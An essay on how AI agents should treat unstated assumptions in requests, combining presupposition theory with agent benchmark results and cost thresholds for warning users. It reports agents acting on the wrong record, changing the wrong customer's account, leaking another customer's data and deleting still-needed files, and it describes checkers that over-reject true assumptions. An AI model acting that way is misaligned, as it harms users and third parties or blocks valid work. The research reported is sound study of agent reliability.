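Linguists use the term *presupposition* for a precondition that a request takes for granted without asserting it. One standard test is to negate the sentence and check whether it still implies the precondition. "Don't renew the permit for my car" still implies that Maya has a car.

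Lewis (1979), in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game*, observed that it is surprisingly hard to say something unacceptable by presupposing too much, because listeners usually supply whatever is missing. Someone who didn't know that Fred had children, and hears that all Fred's children are asleep, starts taking it for granted that he has some. Adding "and Fred has children" afterwards therefore sounds odd, though saying it first would have been fine. Lewis called this adjustment *accommodation*, and Abbott (2006), in *Unaccommodating presuppositions*, credits him with introducing the term in this sense. Under Lewis's rule, a missing presupposition comes into existence as soon as somebody says something that requires it, "provided that nobody objects".

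Most instructions depend on this rule. An agent that hears "my car" for the first time can assume its principal has a car and continue with the task. But the rule works only if somebody is there to object. In Lewis's example, a listener can reply that France has three kings. When Maya sends an instruction and goes into a meeting, only her agent can object, and to do that it must compare her request with what it knows.

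*Lewis: Scorekeeping*, a handout from an MIT philosophy of language course, raises a possible limit to the rule. Accommodation can fill a gap in what the listener believes, but it is less clear that it can overturn an existing belief. Which case applies to Maya's agent depends on how it recorded finding no mention of a car. If the profile records only what the search covered, her words fill a gap. If it contains "Maya has no car", they contradict an existing belief.

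### Replies that correct a false assumption

*Indirect Responses to Loaded Questions* (Kaplan, 1978) examines this problem in computer systems that answer questions in ordinary English. Suppose a lecturer asks a database which students failed a course last spring, but the university didn't run the course then. The direct answer, an empty list, is correct but lets the lecturer believe that everyone passed. A helpful reply would explain that the course didn't run. Similarly, if Maya asks her agent which of her car insurance bills are unpaid and it answers "none", she will assume that it found some bills and that she has paid them. If the agent found no bills at all, it should tell her.

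A plan can also depend on false assumptions. *A Model of Plan Inference That Distinguishes Between the Beliefs of Actors and Observers* (Pollack, 1986) describes someone who wants to talk to Kathy and asks for the hospital's phone number, unaware that Kathy has already gone home. Earlier programs for inferring people's plans assumed that the person and the program had the same beliefs about what each action would achieve, so they had no principled way to answer when the person was mistaken.

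Pollack treated a plan as a set of beliefs and intentions. A person has a plan if they believe they can carry out each step and that the steps will achieve their goal, and if they intend to take the steps for that purpose. The plan is invalid if any of those beliefs is false.

The best reply depends on which belief is wrong. In one of Pollack's examples, a user wants to stop Tom from reading a mail file by making it readable only by faculty. If the system has no such setting, the reply should say so and could suggest a password-protected directory instead. If the setting exists but Tom is the system manager, the reply should give the command and add that file permissions don't apply to him. Either way, the user learns what was wrong and can change the plan. Similarly, an assistant that can't find a permit to renew should tell Maya that, because "I can't do that" wouldn't give her anything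 to correct.

Pollack also assumed that the program's beliefs were complete and correct. She thought this reasonable for a system that answers questions, but noted that a more general one would sometimes have to revise its beliefs after finding a disagreement. An agent with an inferred profile will sometimes have to do the same. If the profile conflicts with what Maya believes about whether she has a car, the profile is more likely to be wrong.

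### Seen, answered or disclosed

*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the theory of presupposition to set a standard for when an agent may act, and tests current agents against it. Let σ be the set of states of the world that fit what the agent has observed, and φ the set of states in which a certain claim is true.

- The claim is settled if σ ⊆ φ, meaning that it is true in every state that fits the evidence.
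- It is refuted if σ ∩ φ = ∅, meaning that it is true in none of them.
- Otherwise it is open.

An agent may act only if each claim behind the action meets one of three conditions before the user loses the chance to object:

- **Seen.** What the agent has observed settles the claim as true.
- **Answered.** The agent raised the claim as an open question, and the user either resolved it in favour of the action or told the agent to go ahead anyway.
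- **Disclosed.** The agent told the user about the claim while the action could still be undone.

In one test task, a user asks an agent to cancel "the flight reservation for Sophia Silva", which assumes that only one reservation matches. Zhao and colleagues wrote 16 such tasks, gave each agent tools to search, open records, and take one permanent action, and varied what the search returned. The table shows the share of runs in which agents took the action without asking. The first column of figures is the average for 36 earlier agents, and the others show results for the newest Claude and GPT models that the team could use in October 2026.

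| What the search returned | Earlier agents | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 sol | GPT-6 astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The only matching record | 80% | 100% | 96% | 98% |
| One of two matches, with no sign of the other | 79% | 100% | 93% | 96% |
| One of two, with a note that others may match | 79% | 3% | 14% | 9% |
| One of two, with the limit mentioned only in the tool's description | 84% | 38% | 81% | 68% |
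| One of two, with a count of two | 54% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both matches | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Most of the earlier agents could report the count correctly when asked, yet most of those still acted in at least a quarter of the runs that included it. The earlier agents acted in 8.4% of the runs in which they opened the second record, compared with 73.9% of the runs in which they didn't. They chose whether to open it, so part of that gap may reflect how cautious they already were. But when gpt-oss-120b went from low to high reasoning effort, it opened the second record in 95% of runs instead of 8%, and its rate of acting fell from 95% to 3%. It still acted almost every time when there was only one record. The three newest models opened the second record every time the search counted it.

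Telling agents to be careful worked less well. Adding an instruction to act only within what the user's words authorise, and to ask if several records match, cut the earlier agents' rate with a count from 54% to 9%. But 16 of the 36 agents then rarely acted even when only one record matched, and only seven became selective.

Making the action reversible didn't lead agents to disclose their doubts either. In a trial with 13 earlier agents, those that had held back became more willing to act once they could undo the action. Of the 12 that acted when the search counted a second record, 11 mentioned another match in at most half the runs where they acted.

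If an agent's lookups don't show whether there is one record or two, no instruction can make it selective about when to ask. Zhao and colleagues prove this. An agent chooses each step from what it has read so far. If everything it can read is equally probable in both situations, then so is each possible next step, and the agent acts before its first question equally often in both. If the probabilities differ slightly, the two rates can differ by at most the largest gap between the two situations in the probability of any set of transcripts.

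This result also applies to Maya's car. Two women could send the same request and have identical mailboxes, even though one has a car and all the mail about it goes to her partner, while the other sold hers for cash. No agent can treat them differently on the basis of those mailboxes, however well it reasons. It would need another source or an answer from the women themselves.

### Claims the user states outright

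In another 16 tasks, the user gave a reason that the record could check, such as "Delete the folder 'Q3 Drafts'. It is empty." In half the runs the folder did contain one item, and the search result either counted the item or listed it. Here are the results for the 27 earlier agents that usually acted when the claim was true:

| Share of runs in which agents acted | Record empty | One item, counted | One item, listed |
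|---|---|---|---|
| The user claims that the record is empty | 95% | 28% | 29% |
| The user makes no such claim | 83% | 67% | 69% |

A count now stopped agents as often as a listing did. Stating the claim also made agents more likely to check it. They opened the contents of a non-empty record in 42% of runs, up from 13%. The three newest models never acted on a false claim. The second row isn't an error rate, because a user who never called the folder empty may well want to delete its contents.

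A false claim about a competing record had the opposite effect. When the user added "There is only one flight reservation for Sophia Silva" but the search found two, the 18 earlier agents that reliably acted on a single record acted 78% of the time, up from 65% without the claim. Zhao and colleagues suggest that these agents checked claims against the record they were about to change, but trusted claims about other records. The two sets of tasks also differ in subject and wording, so this explanation is a guess.

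These results suggest an easy precaution that nobody seems to have tested on personal records. "My car" presupposes that the speaker has a car without stating it. The agent could write the presupposition as a separate claim, "Maya has a car", and then check it the way the better agents checked whether the folder was empty.

### Two customers with the same name

Zhao and colleagues also tested cases where nothing seems wrong. They took 87 tasks from tau-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves an online shop's customers, and added a second customer with the same name and postal code as the one making the request. The benchmark's lookup tool returns only the first match. Another model played the customer making the request and could give a street address if asked.

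| Lookup | Changed the wrong account | Revealed the other customer's data | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only one customer exists | Not possible | Not possible | 66.0% |
| First match only, other customer first | 25.8% | 92.0% | 11.8% |
| Every match | 4.2% | 30.1% | 54.9% |
| Every match, with part of the street hidden | 0.9% | 7.6% | 64.5% |
| No account until the street matches | 0% | 0% | 66.5% |

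The 13 earlier agents in these figures changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations, usually without questioning whose account it was. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 sol did hardly better, with 18 wrong-account changes in 80 conversations. Both had opened the second record every time a search included it in the result count, but this lookup gave no hint that a second record existed.

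Hiding part of the street prevented most of the wrong changes but caused a smaller leak. To find out which customer was asking, agents read out both options, which revealed the other person's street in nearly two-thirds of the conversations where this could happen. The lookup that checked the street itself avoided every error by design, as long as the customer knew the address and gave it truthfully. A real shop would need stronger proof of identity, since other people might know a customer's street.

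Real tools have the same weakness. The team surveyed 418 lookup tools. Excluding those built for benchmarks, about 40% of the tools that limited their results gave no sign that more records might exist. Most of these had received such a sign from the underlying service and dropped it. Nearly all of them return at least ten records, so they would hide a second customer much less often than the benchmark's tool does. But a mailbox search for "insurance" can easily match more than ten emails.

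### Assumptions that nobody mentions

Some preconditions don't appear in the wording. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, tested 16 models on 205 requests to an agent operating a simulated iPhone. Each request had an unstated requirement that the user would expect the agent to respect. For instance, a request to delete old documents doesn't cover files from active projects. The agents could inspect the phone but couldn't ask the user anything.

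The best model, GPT-5.2 Pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of the scenarios. It met 72.7% of the individual requirements on average, so many of its failures were partial. The scores are low partly because the researchers kept only scenarios that at least one leading model had failed and at least one had passed.

Many of the failures happened because agents acted without first looking up relevant information. In one scenario, a user wanted captions during a lecture, and most agents turned them on for the phone. One lookup would have shown that the lecture was playing through an Apple TV with its own caption settings. Gemini 3 Flash checked first and got it right. More reasoning time made little difference on average, raising some models' scores by a point or two and lowering others'.

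Labelbox, the company behind the test, has since added more models to its leaderboard, *Implicit intelligence* (2026). Claude Opus 4.6 leads with 53.2%, ahead of the later Opus 4.7 at 45.9% and GPT-5.4 at 27.3%. The leaderboard includes none of the models that lead the field in late 2026. Even Opus 4.6 made a mistake that a search would have prevented. When asked to clear out old interview recordings, it deleted four that were past their retention date, although unfinished reminders still referred to two of them. Gemini 3 Flash, which scored 30.2% overall, checked the reminders and kept those two.

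### Why a conflict with the profile is a reason to look

In the experiments with flights and folders, the record could refute the claim. If an airline's booking system contains two reservations for Sophia Silva, the assumption that there is only one is false, because reservations exist in that system. Maya's mailbox doesn't determine whether she has a car, so finding no mention of one there can make "Maya has a car" improbable but can't refute it. That claim is open by the definition that Zhao and colleagues use.

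Such a conflict is evidence that an agent shouldn't ignore, but an agent that treats it as a refutation will turn down valid requests. Taken literally, the look-or-ask standard requires looking or asking about every open claim, however unlikely a problem is. Most facts about a person are open in this sense, so the agent would be back to asking Maya several questions about a $30 permit.

Accommodation is a more practical starting point when the principal is the best authority on the fact. The agent accepts what she takes for granted unless it has reason to doubt it, such as a conflict with the profile. If there is a conflict, the agent should first look for evidence itself, because this takes none of her attention and may confirm or refute the claim. The conflict also helps the agent choose which of the permit's six preconditions to check first.

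An agent can use an inference to decide what to look up even when the inference is too unreliable to act on. *AURA* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that estimates the gap between a question's literal meaning and what the user wants to know. For example, someone who asks where Lin Wei is may want to know whether she is free to talk. The larger the estimated gap, the more lookups the agent may make, up to five. On 100 questions, this modestly improved how well the agent's answers covered the unstated need.

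The estimate was a poor measure of how much a lookup would help, and even tended to be slightly higher when lookups helped less. Still, the improvement came from the limit it placed on lookups. The method added nothing when the agent already had the information or couldn't reach it. It also lowered accuracy on plain factual questions, where an agent that averaged 1.4 lookups scored 0.70 and one that always ran all eight available lookups scored 0.77. But the selective agent exposed much less private information, which matters when the lookups search somebody's mail. Li and colleagues used a small, older model for most of this work, so the effects may differ in size for current agents.

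A search is worth running only if its result would probably differ depending on whether the claim is true. Maya's agent would learn nothing by searching for garage bills again, since it has already found none, but it might learn something by searching for last year's permit.

Some records are complete enough to show that a request assumes something false, rather than only giving the agent a reason to check. Suppose Maya asks her agent to dispute the second gym charge of November on the card it can read, and the complete list of transactions for that month shows only one. The list refutes her assumption that this card was charged twice, so the agent shouldn't file the dispute. Before replying, it should confirm that the list isn't cut off and that no payment is pending. It should then claim only what the list shows, such as "I see one gym charge on this card in November", because she may have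 been charged twice on different cards.

Searching the record is also not enough when a mistake would be hard to undo. Suppose another principal asks an agent to cancel the insurance on "the car I've sold", and the record contains a garage bill from last week. He may have had the car serviced for its buyer, or the sale may have fallen through. If the agent finds no trace of a completed sale, it still doesn't know whether he sold the car, and cancelling could leave him driving without insurance. Accommodation alone doesn't justify going ahead, even though he is the best authority on what he has sold. The agent has to wait until he or further evidence settles whether the sale went through.

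A request can be unsafe even if it doesn't conflict with the agent's profile. In the shop experiment, the customer's request matched the account the agent found, but it was the wrong account. An agent should check the preconditions before any action that is permanent or affects somebody else, whether or not the request conflicts with its profile.

### Renewing the permit

In case A, the agent would need to look for Maya's old permit even if it had no doubts, because the council will want the number plate. The same search checks several preconditions, including whether she had a permit and whether there is only one.

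Suppose the agent finds a confirmation from last year, with a number plate and her address in Alder Street. If nothing suggests she has since sold the car, the agent can renew the permit. If it found two current permits with different plates, it would have the same problem as with the two Sophia Silvas and would have to find out which one she meant.

An empty search result should barely change the agent's belief that she has a car. Before the search, the chance was 99.5%, counting her words "my car" and allowing for mail that goes elsewhere. If the search comes up empty for 40% of people in her position who have a car and 80% of those who don't, the chance falls only to 99.0%. The agent still needs the number plate to complete the form, and it can ask for that without questioning whether she owns a car.

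A message from someone thanking her for the car would matter far more. If such a message were 500 times as likely to turn up for a person without a car as for a person with one, the chance that she has a car would fall to 28%. She might have bought another car since, but the agent could no longer renew the permit on her word alone.

### Acting on the email about the account

In case B, the presupposition comes from a stranger, whose email says that Maya's account is locked and so takes for granted that she has one. A reader who starts to worry about the lock has already accepted that the account exists. This helps fraudsters, because the reader thinks about how to unlock the account instead of whether it exists.

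Lewis's rule describes how conversation tends to work, and it doesn't oblige an agent to believe whatever an unknown sender takes for granted. Maya is the authority on her own car, but nobody has yet shown that this sender is an authority on her bank accounts. Her agent should therefore list what the email's instructions require, without accepting any of the sender's assumptions. For example, an instruction to sign in through a link makes sense only if she has an account, the bank sent the message, and the link leads to the bank.

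None of these claims is settled. The profile makes an account unlikely but doesn't disprove the first claim. Because the profile conflicts with the email, the agent has a reason to search further for signs of an account.

The agent must carry out that search without relying on links or contact details in the email. Opening the link is itself an action, and it could tell a criminal that somebody reads the mailbox. Calling a phone number in the message wouldn't help either, because whoever answers will probably confirm the story. The agent can take the bank's address from its records or a public register and compare it with the sender's. A mismatch would be strong evidence that the email is fake.

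## Deciding whether to warn the principal

After these checks, Maya's agent still has some doubt in both cases. There is a small chance that she has no car to park, and the email about her locked account is probably fake. The agent now has to decide whether to send her a *flag*, which is a warning to the principal that an action seems to rest on something untrue. A flag can prevent a mistake, but it also takes up attention, and a principal who gets too many may stop reading them.

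The agent could weigh the burden of asking a question against the loss that asking might prevent. Or it could refuse to act on any unconfirmed claim until it has checked or asked, however likely the claim is to be true.

### Weighing a question against a loss

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) described LookOut, a Microsoft program that read the email a person had open and estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule something. LookOut filled in an appointment if the probability was high, asked the person if it was in between, and did nothing if it was low.

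Horvitz derived the cut-off points from the value of each outcome. If p is the probability that the person wants an appointment, then

value of acting = p × (value of a wanted appointment) + (1 − p) × (value of an unwanted one)

The value of doing nothing has the same form, so both values are straight lines when plotted against p, and acting is better once p passes the point where they cross. Asking adds a third line. A needless question usually annoys people less than an unwanted appointment, but if they want the appointment, making it is better than asking. Asking is therefore best when p is in the middle range.

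Maya's permit needs only one cut-off point. LookOut could do nothing because nobody had asked it for anything, but if the agent quietly dropped Maya's request, she would believe she had a permit. It has to go ahead or flag. Let p now be the probability that a precondition is false, L the avoidable loss, and c the cost of interrupting her. If the agent goes ahead, it loses p × L on average. If it asks and she answers correctly, it loses only c. So it should flag when

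p × L > c

L includes only the loss that a warning would prevent, so it is less than the price of the permit if the council refunds mistaken permits or if Maya would ignore the warning.

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a more general version that also works when there are many possible answers. The agent works out the value of its best action for each answer it might get, averages these values, weighted by how likely each answer is, and subtracts the value of the best action it could take without asking. It asks only if the difference exceeds the burden of asking.

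For the permit, this gives the same result as the simple rule. Suppose there is a 2.86% chance that Maya has no car, a valid permit would save her a $60 fine, and a useless one would waste $30. Renewing now is worth an average of 0.9714 × 60 − 0.0286 × 30, or $57.43. If the agent knew whether she had a car before deciding, the average would be $58.29. The difference is $0.86, which is p × L.

Dong and colleagues tested their method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing animals, diagnosing illnesses, choosing flights and shopping. The models estimated the probabilities themselves. The method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

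The method did worse when the penalty for asking questions was higher. In one set of tests with Gemini, it scored −0.96 at the highest penalty, while an agent that never asked scored 0. With accurate probabilities, the method should do at least as well on average as never asking, so Gemini probably overestimated how much its questions would help. The models' confidence was reasonably accurate for animals but less so for illnesses.

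### Looking or asking whatever the odds

Zhao and colleagues propose a look-or-ask standard that has no probability threshold. They support it partly with agency law, citing a 1958 American Law Institute text. Under that text, an agent who should realise that an instruction could have conflicting interpretations is ordinarily not authorised to act. On this view, a 97% chance of having found the right reservation doesn't give an agent permission to cancel it.

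In practice, the standard also doesn't require the agent to estimate p and L, which it may get badly wrong. It protects people the calculation may leave out, such as a stranger with the same name whose flight the agent might cancel.

Its weakness is that the agent has to ask too many questions. If a search tool shows only the first match, the agent must ask every time, even when only one record exists.

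The two positions are closer than they seem for actions the principal can undo, because the standard lets an agent act first and disclose its doubt while the principal can still reverse the action. If the council allows cancellations for a week, the agent can renew the permit and include the number plate and the last day to cancel in its confirmation. Maya can read that in a few seconds and doesn't have to reply.

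It makes sense for an agent to weigh the downsides when an action takes little effort, is reversible and affects only the principal, and to check or ask before taking one that is permanent or affects somebody else.

### What the agent does about the permit

In case A, the estimate that gives the silence full weight leaves a 2.86% chance that Maya has no car. The loss in that case would be $30, so the expected loss is $0.86. If an interruption costs her $1 in time and attention, the agent should renew the permit without asking her whether she has a car. If it has to ask her for the number plate anyway, her answer will remove most of the remaining doubt without a second interruption.

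The agent should then add "my car" to the profile's list of things she has stated, and note that mail about the car probably goes somewhere the agent can't read. Otherwise it will have the same doubt next year and may bother her with it.

### What the agent does about the locked account

Case B starts without a request from Maya. The chance that the bank sent the email, which asks her to sign in through a link, is about 1%. Suppose that signing in on a fake site would cost her $2,000, and that one person in 50 would do so without a warning. The avoidable loss is then

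0.99 × 0.02 × $2,000 = $39.60

or about 40 times the cost of interrupting her. The agent should stop, leave the link unopened, and warn her.

A flag that tells her to check through the bank's own app is useful whether the email is genuine or fake. Deleting the email without telling her would be a mistake, because a genuine warning would matter to her.

If she gets several such emails a week, the agent shouldn't send a notification for each one. It can notify her about the first and label the rest with a warning that she will see only if she opens them.

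### Permanent losses and poor estimates

The agent should flag a possible problem when its probability exceeds the cost of an interruption divided by the avoidable loss. The losses here are illustrative, and the interruption again costs $1.

| Request | Avoidable loss | Flag if the chance of a false precondition is above |
|---|---|---|
| Renew a permit that the council refunds, less a $5 fee | $5 | 20% |
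| Renew a permit with no refund | $30 | 3.3% |
| Cancel the insurance on "the car I've sold" | $3,000 | 0.033% |
| Send the deposit for a house to "my solicitor" | $20,000 | 0.005% |

No agent can reliably tell a 0.005% chance from a 0.05% one, so when a possible loss is large and permanent, the agent can rarely be sure enough to skip the question. In those cases, the cost rule leads to nearly the same behaviour as the look-or-ask standard.

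Case A is close to its threshold, so a small change in the estimate can reverse the decision. If the likelihood ratio for "my car" were 400 instead of 500, the expected loss would be $1.07 and the agent should ask. It should also ask if it started from New York City's rate of car ownership, which gives an expected loss of $1.21.

Neither result is very concerning, because an agent that wrongly went ahead at $1.07 would lose only $0.07 on average. A 30% chance that car mail goes elsewhere also cuts the expected loss to about $0.15, and asking would then be worthwhile only if the ratio fell below 70.

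Uncertainty about the probability matters more when the loss is large. Suppose $2,000 is at risk, and the agent thinks the chance of a false precondition is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1%. The expected loss is $0.20 at the lower figure and $20 at the higher one, for an average of $10.10. The agent should therefore ask, even though the lower figure alone would justify going ahead.

A poor estimate can also lead an agent to flag valid requests. An agent that is too confident in what it infers from silence will often think that a principal has no car or account when they do.

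### Assistants that go along with a mistake

*PRAGMA* (Yu, Koh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether assistants notice when a user's assumption conflicts with the user's earlier conversations. The test used about 160,000 tokens of generated conversation for each of 100 invented users. In one group of questions, the user asks for practical advice but has mixed up several earlier events. A good reply corrects the mistake before giving the advice.

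With GPT-5-mini writing the replies, nine search and memory systems produced a suitable correction only 2% to 8% of the time. When Yu and colleagues gave the model exactly the right conversations, it succeeded 4% of the time, and a short summary of the evidence raised that to 12%, so finding the evidence wasn't the main difficulty.

Telling the model that the user's assumption might be wrong raised the rate to between 60% and 80%. Having the model list inconsistencies before replying raised the rate to between 87% and 100%. The models could therefore usually find the conflict when told to look for it. Even when they listed inconsistencies first, though, their replies cited the right evidence for the correction only 59% to 80% of the time.

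Every question in this part of the test contained a mistake, so the results don't show how often the same instructions would lead an assistant to correct users who were right. Developers therefore can't conclude from these results alone that an assistant should always look for mistakes.

### Assistants that correct too much

In *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) compared ways of getting models to detect false presuppositions. They scored the answers on questions that contained a false presupposition and on ordinary questions. Methods that did better on questions with false presuppositions tended to do worse on ordinary ones.

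To find out which matters more in practice, Wang and colleagues labelled 100 questions that real people had asked chatbots. Only about 13% contained a false presupposition. When they weighted the scores to match that rate, simply answering the question was the best method overall.

Most of the damage came from the step that checks each presupposition, because the models tended to reject whatever they couldn't confirm. This resembles the over-closure that CROWN-QA measured. Gemini 3 Flash, with web search, recognised 93.7% of the false presuppositions in a set of factual questions but only 76.3% of the true ones. On questions about cancer, the figures were 96% and 31%. Asking Gemini to reason first usually made it reject more true presuppositions.

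Suppose an assistant checked 1,000 presuppositions with the same accuracy as on the factual set, and 13% of them were false. It would correctly object to about 122 and wrongly object to about 206, so nearly two-thirds of its objections would be mistaken. People presumably know more about their own cars than about the subjects they bring to a chatbot. If only 3% of their presuppositions about their cars were false, about 230 of the assistant's 258 objections would be mistaken.

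This gets worse when a request has several preconditions. Maya's permit has six. If a checker accepted each true precondition 76.3% of the time and its errors were independent, it would wrongly reject at least one of the six in 80% of valid requests.

Both studies used models weaker than the best of late 2026, and neither tested actions based on someone's mail. Still, they suggest that an agent should treat looking for conflicts and deciding whether to mention them as separate steps. It can check every request for false assumptions, but it shouldn't flag an assumption it merely failed to confirm unless the expected loss justifies doing so.

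### What happens to warnings people see too often

Hospitals have long used software that warns people about their own decisions. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies of alerts about possible drug interactions. Clinicians overrode 79.8% of the alerts, and rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%.

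Clinicians can be right to override an alert. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, a 2026 review, points out that the alert may be a duplicate or the clinician may already know of an exception. In the studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues covered, reviewers judged anywhere from 3.2% to over 90% of overrides inappropriate. So when a principal dismisses a flag, an agent can't tell from the dismissal alone whether the flag was useless or the principal was tired of flags.

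Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, looked for causes of alert fatigue in the records of 112 primary care clinicians, who had received almost 1.3 million reminders about recommended care. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder they received per visit. Acceptance was also 10% lower for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. The number of visits had no clear effect, and responses to newly introduced reminders did not decline over time. These results come from comparing clinicians, not from an experiment, but they suggest that an agent should avoid clustering or repeating its flags.

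People also ignore warnings about their own money. *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (Ebert et al., 2023) describes a study in which 53% of participants clicked through security warnings on a banking site and entered their passwords. It also cites a brain-imaging study in which the response to a security warning was already weaker the second time people saw it.

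AI agents have the same problem with requests for permission. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. In a trial with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Testers rejected only 13.6% of these commands, and the rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic was arguing for an automated check that replaces most prompts. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, and people may be more careful with their own files, but even the early rejection rate is low.

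*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, an August 2026 experiment, also found that people often approve actions they should question. Across its three conditions, participants approved 40% to 67% of the prompts for actions that went beyond the task.

The content of prompts probably matters as well as their number. Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. According to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), one reason people can't make informed decisions is that prompts show a command but not its effect on their files. "Renew the parking permit for $30?" has a similar fault because it leaves out the car.

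These findings mean that a flag can make the principal less likely to act on other warnings, in addition to taking time to read. If Maya reacted as Ancker's clinicians did, which nobody has tested, a needless question about her car would make her 30% less likely to act on an accompanying warning about the fake email. The warning is worth $39.60, so the question would cost about $12 in lost protection, far more than the $1 assumed for the interruption.

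An agent could try to learn from experience how often its principal wants to hear from it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Why Bother Me Again?* with four simulated users over 99 sessions covering four months of their lives. The users had preferences about things like how much the agent should do on its own, and revealed them only by reacting to what it did. Some preferences differed between work and personal life, and five per user changed during that time.

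Agents with memory systems that search past sessions did no better than agents with no memory. Keeping notes in files helped, but agents then applied preferences in the wrong setting. Even when the right preference was available, the models often reverted to their default behavior.

Repeated approval is poor evidence of a preference because it may reflect fatigue or a need to keep working, as *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns. Developers should therefore let principals set the threshold themselves, for instance by choosing an amount below which the agent doesn't ask. LookOut's users could already adjust its thresholds in 1999.

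### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave. The October 27, 2025 version asks the assistant to consider which actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent and goals, and to ask clarifying questions as appropriate (OpenAI, 2025). In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI expects a model acting as an agent to fill in missing details itself while carefully controlling real-world side effects. An earlier version of the Spec had the headings "Highlight possible misalignments" and "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate", which the blog post *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists among the Spec's guidelines.

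Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) says more broadly that Claude should be exceptionally helpful but also honest and thoughtful. Its summary, *Claude's new constitution*, adds that Claude should speak frankly and treat users as intelligent adults who can decide what is good for them.

None of these passages sets a threshold for asking. OpenAI expects the model to fill in some details and judge which assumptions matter, which is closer to weighing the benefits and drawbacks of asking than to asking about every open claim. Stating an assumption also takes less of the principal's effort than asking about it. The agent can write "Renewed for the car on last year's permit", and Maya needs to reply only if that is wrong.

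### Why a request might not fit the profile

When a request conflicts with the profile, the profile may be out of date, or the principal may be doing something for a relative. The agent should consider these innocent explanations as well as the worrying ones.

| Explanation | What else the record might contain | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Maya has just bought a car | An insurance quote or messages to a seller | Ask for the new number plate |
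| She has moved | A removal invoice or a final electricity bill | Check that the permit is for the right zone |
| The car belongs to a relative | Messages about the relative's car | Ask whose details go on the form |
| A fraudster has misled her | A recent message from a stranger with the same demand | Tell her that the message may be fake |
| Someone else is using her account | A new device or changed contact details | Stop, and reach her another way |

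The fourth explanation limits how far the agent can rely on Maya's own words. Suppose she asks it to pay an overdue toll for her car an hour after a stranger emailed her about one. She is sincerely repeating the stranger's claim, so her request is little evidence that she owes the toll. The agent should check with the toll operator, using contact details that didn't come from the email.

If someone else has taken over Maya's account, asking her in the same chat is useless, because the intruder will answer. The agent has to use a channel the intruder probably doesn't control, such as a phone number Maya set up long before the takeover.

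Intruders are rare enough that most requests don't need a warning. Suppose one request in 10,000 comes from an intruder. The expected loss on a $5,000 payment is then $0.50, which doesn't justify a warning. But if the payment goes to a new account from a new device, and that combination is 50 times as common among intruders as among real principals, the expected loss rises to about $25, and the agent should stop and confirm. This concern hardly applies in case A, because a thief has little reason to renew somebody's parking permit.

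A principal may also object that it isn't the agent's place to question what they do. This objection is stronger when the agent questions a choice than when it questions a factual belief. Maya can be wrong about whether the bank sent an email, but she gets to decide whether a parking permit is worth $30 to her.

PRAGMA includes a group of questions where it is hard to decide whether to warn the principal. The user proposes something that conflicts with how they have been changing over several months, and the assistant scores well for challenging it. Sometimes a challenge would be helpful, but people are free to change direction. An agent can mention the conflict once if the stakes are high, and should then follow the principal's decision without raising it again.

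Principals may also be unpleasantly surprised to learn that the agent has a profile of them. Maya knows that her agent can read her mail, but "I have found no evidence that you own a car" would tell her that it has been drawing conclusions about her possessions. Hiding the profile would be worse, because she couldn't correct it. But a warning should mention only what she needs for the decision she is making.

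### How to word a flag

A good flag states the conflict and asks a question whose answer determines what the agent does next. "Are you sure?" is a poor flag because it doesn't tell Maya what might be wrong, and she can answer "yes" without thinking.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively*, trained a small model to ask better questions about writing tasks, such as reports. They rewarded a question only if answering it required information the model didn't already have. With five questions per task, the trained model helped a separate writing model score 0.65 on a checklist of requirements, compared with 0.50 before training. Training on examples of good conversations instead lowered the score to 0.46. The same test suits an agent deciding whether to flag something to its principal. If the agent already knows the answer, or would do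 the same thing whatever the answer, it shouldn't ask.

| Situation | Poor wording | Better wording |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can't find a number plate for the permit | "You don't appear to own a car. Continue?" | "What's the number plate of the car for this permit?" |
| A principal wants to cancel the insurance on a car he has sold, but a garage serviced it last week | "Your garage bill suggests you still have this car." | "Has the buyer taken over the car? If not, cancelling now could leave it uninsured." |
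| An email claims that Maya's account is locked | "You have no account at this bank." | "I found an email about a locked account at this bank. It's probably fake, so I haven't opened the link. Do you bank there? If so, please check in the bank's own app." |
| A large payment is going to a new account, from a new device | "This isn't like you." | By phone: "Did you ask me today to send $5,000 to a new account?" |

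The better wordings leave out the agent's profile of the principal. The man who sold his car doesn't need to hear that the agent read his garage bill, but the agent should tell him if he asks why it checked.

The agent should send the flag before it does anything permanent, and otherwise wait for a convenient moment. LookOut waited longer before offering help if the email was long, because people needed time to read it. Maya's agent can wait to ask about the number plate until she next opens the chat, unless the permit is about to expire. It should send the warning about the email at once, because she might open the link at any time.

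If Maya says she doesn't bank there, the agent can mark the email as fraudulent and record her answer with the date. If she does bank there, it should correct the profile but still avoid opening the link, because having an account doesn't make the email genuine.
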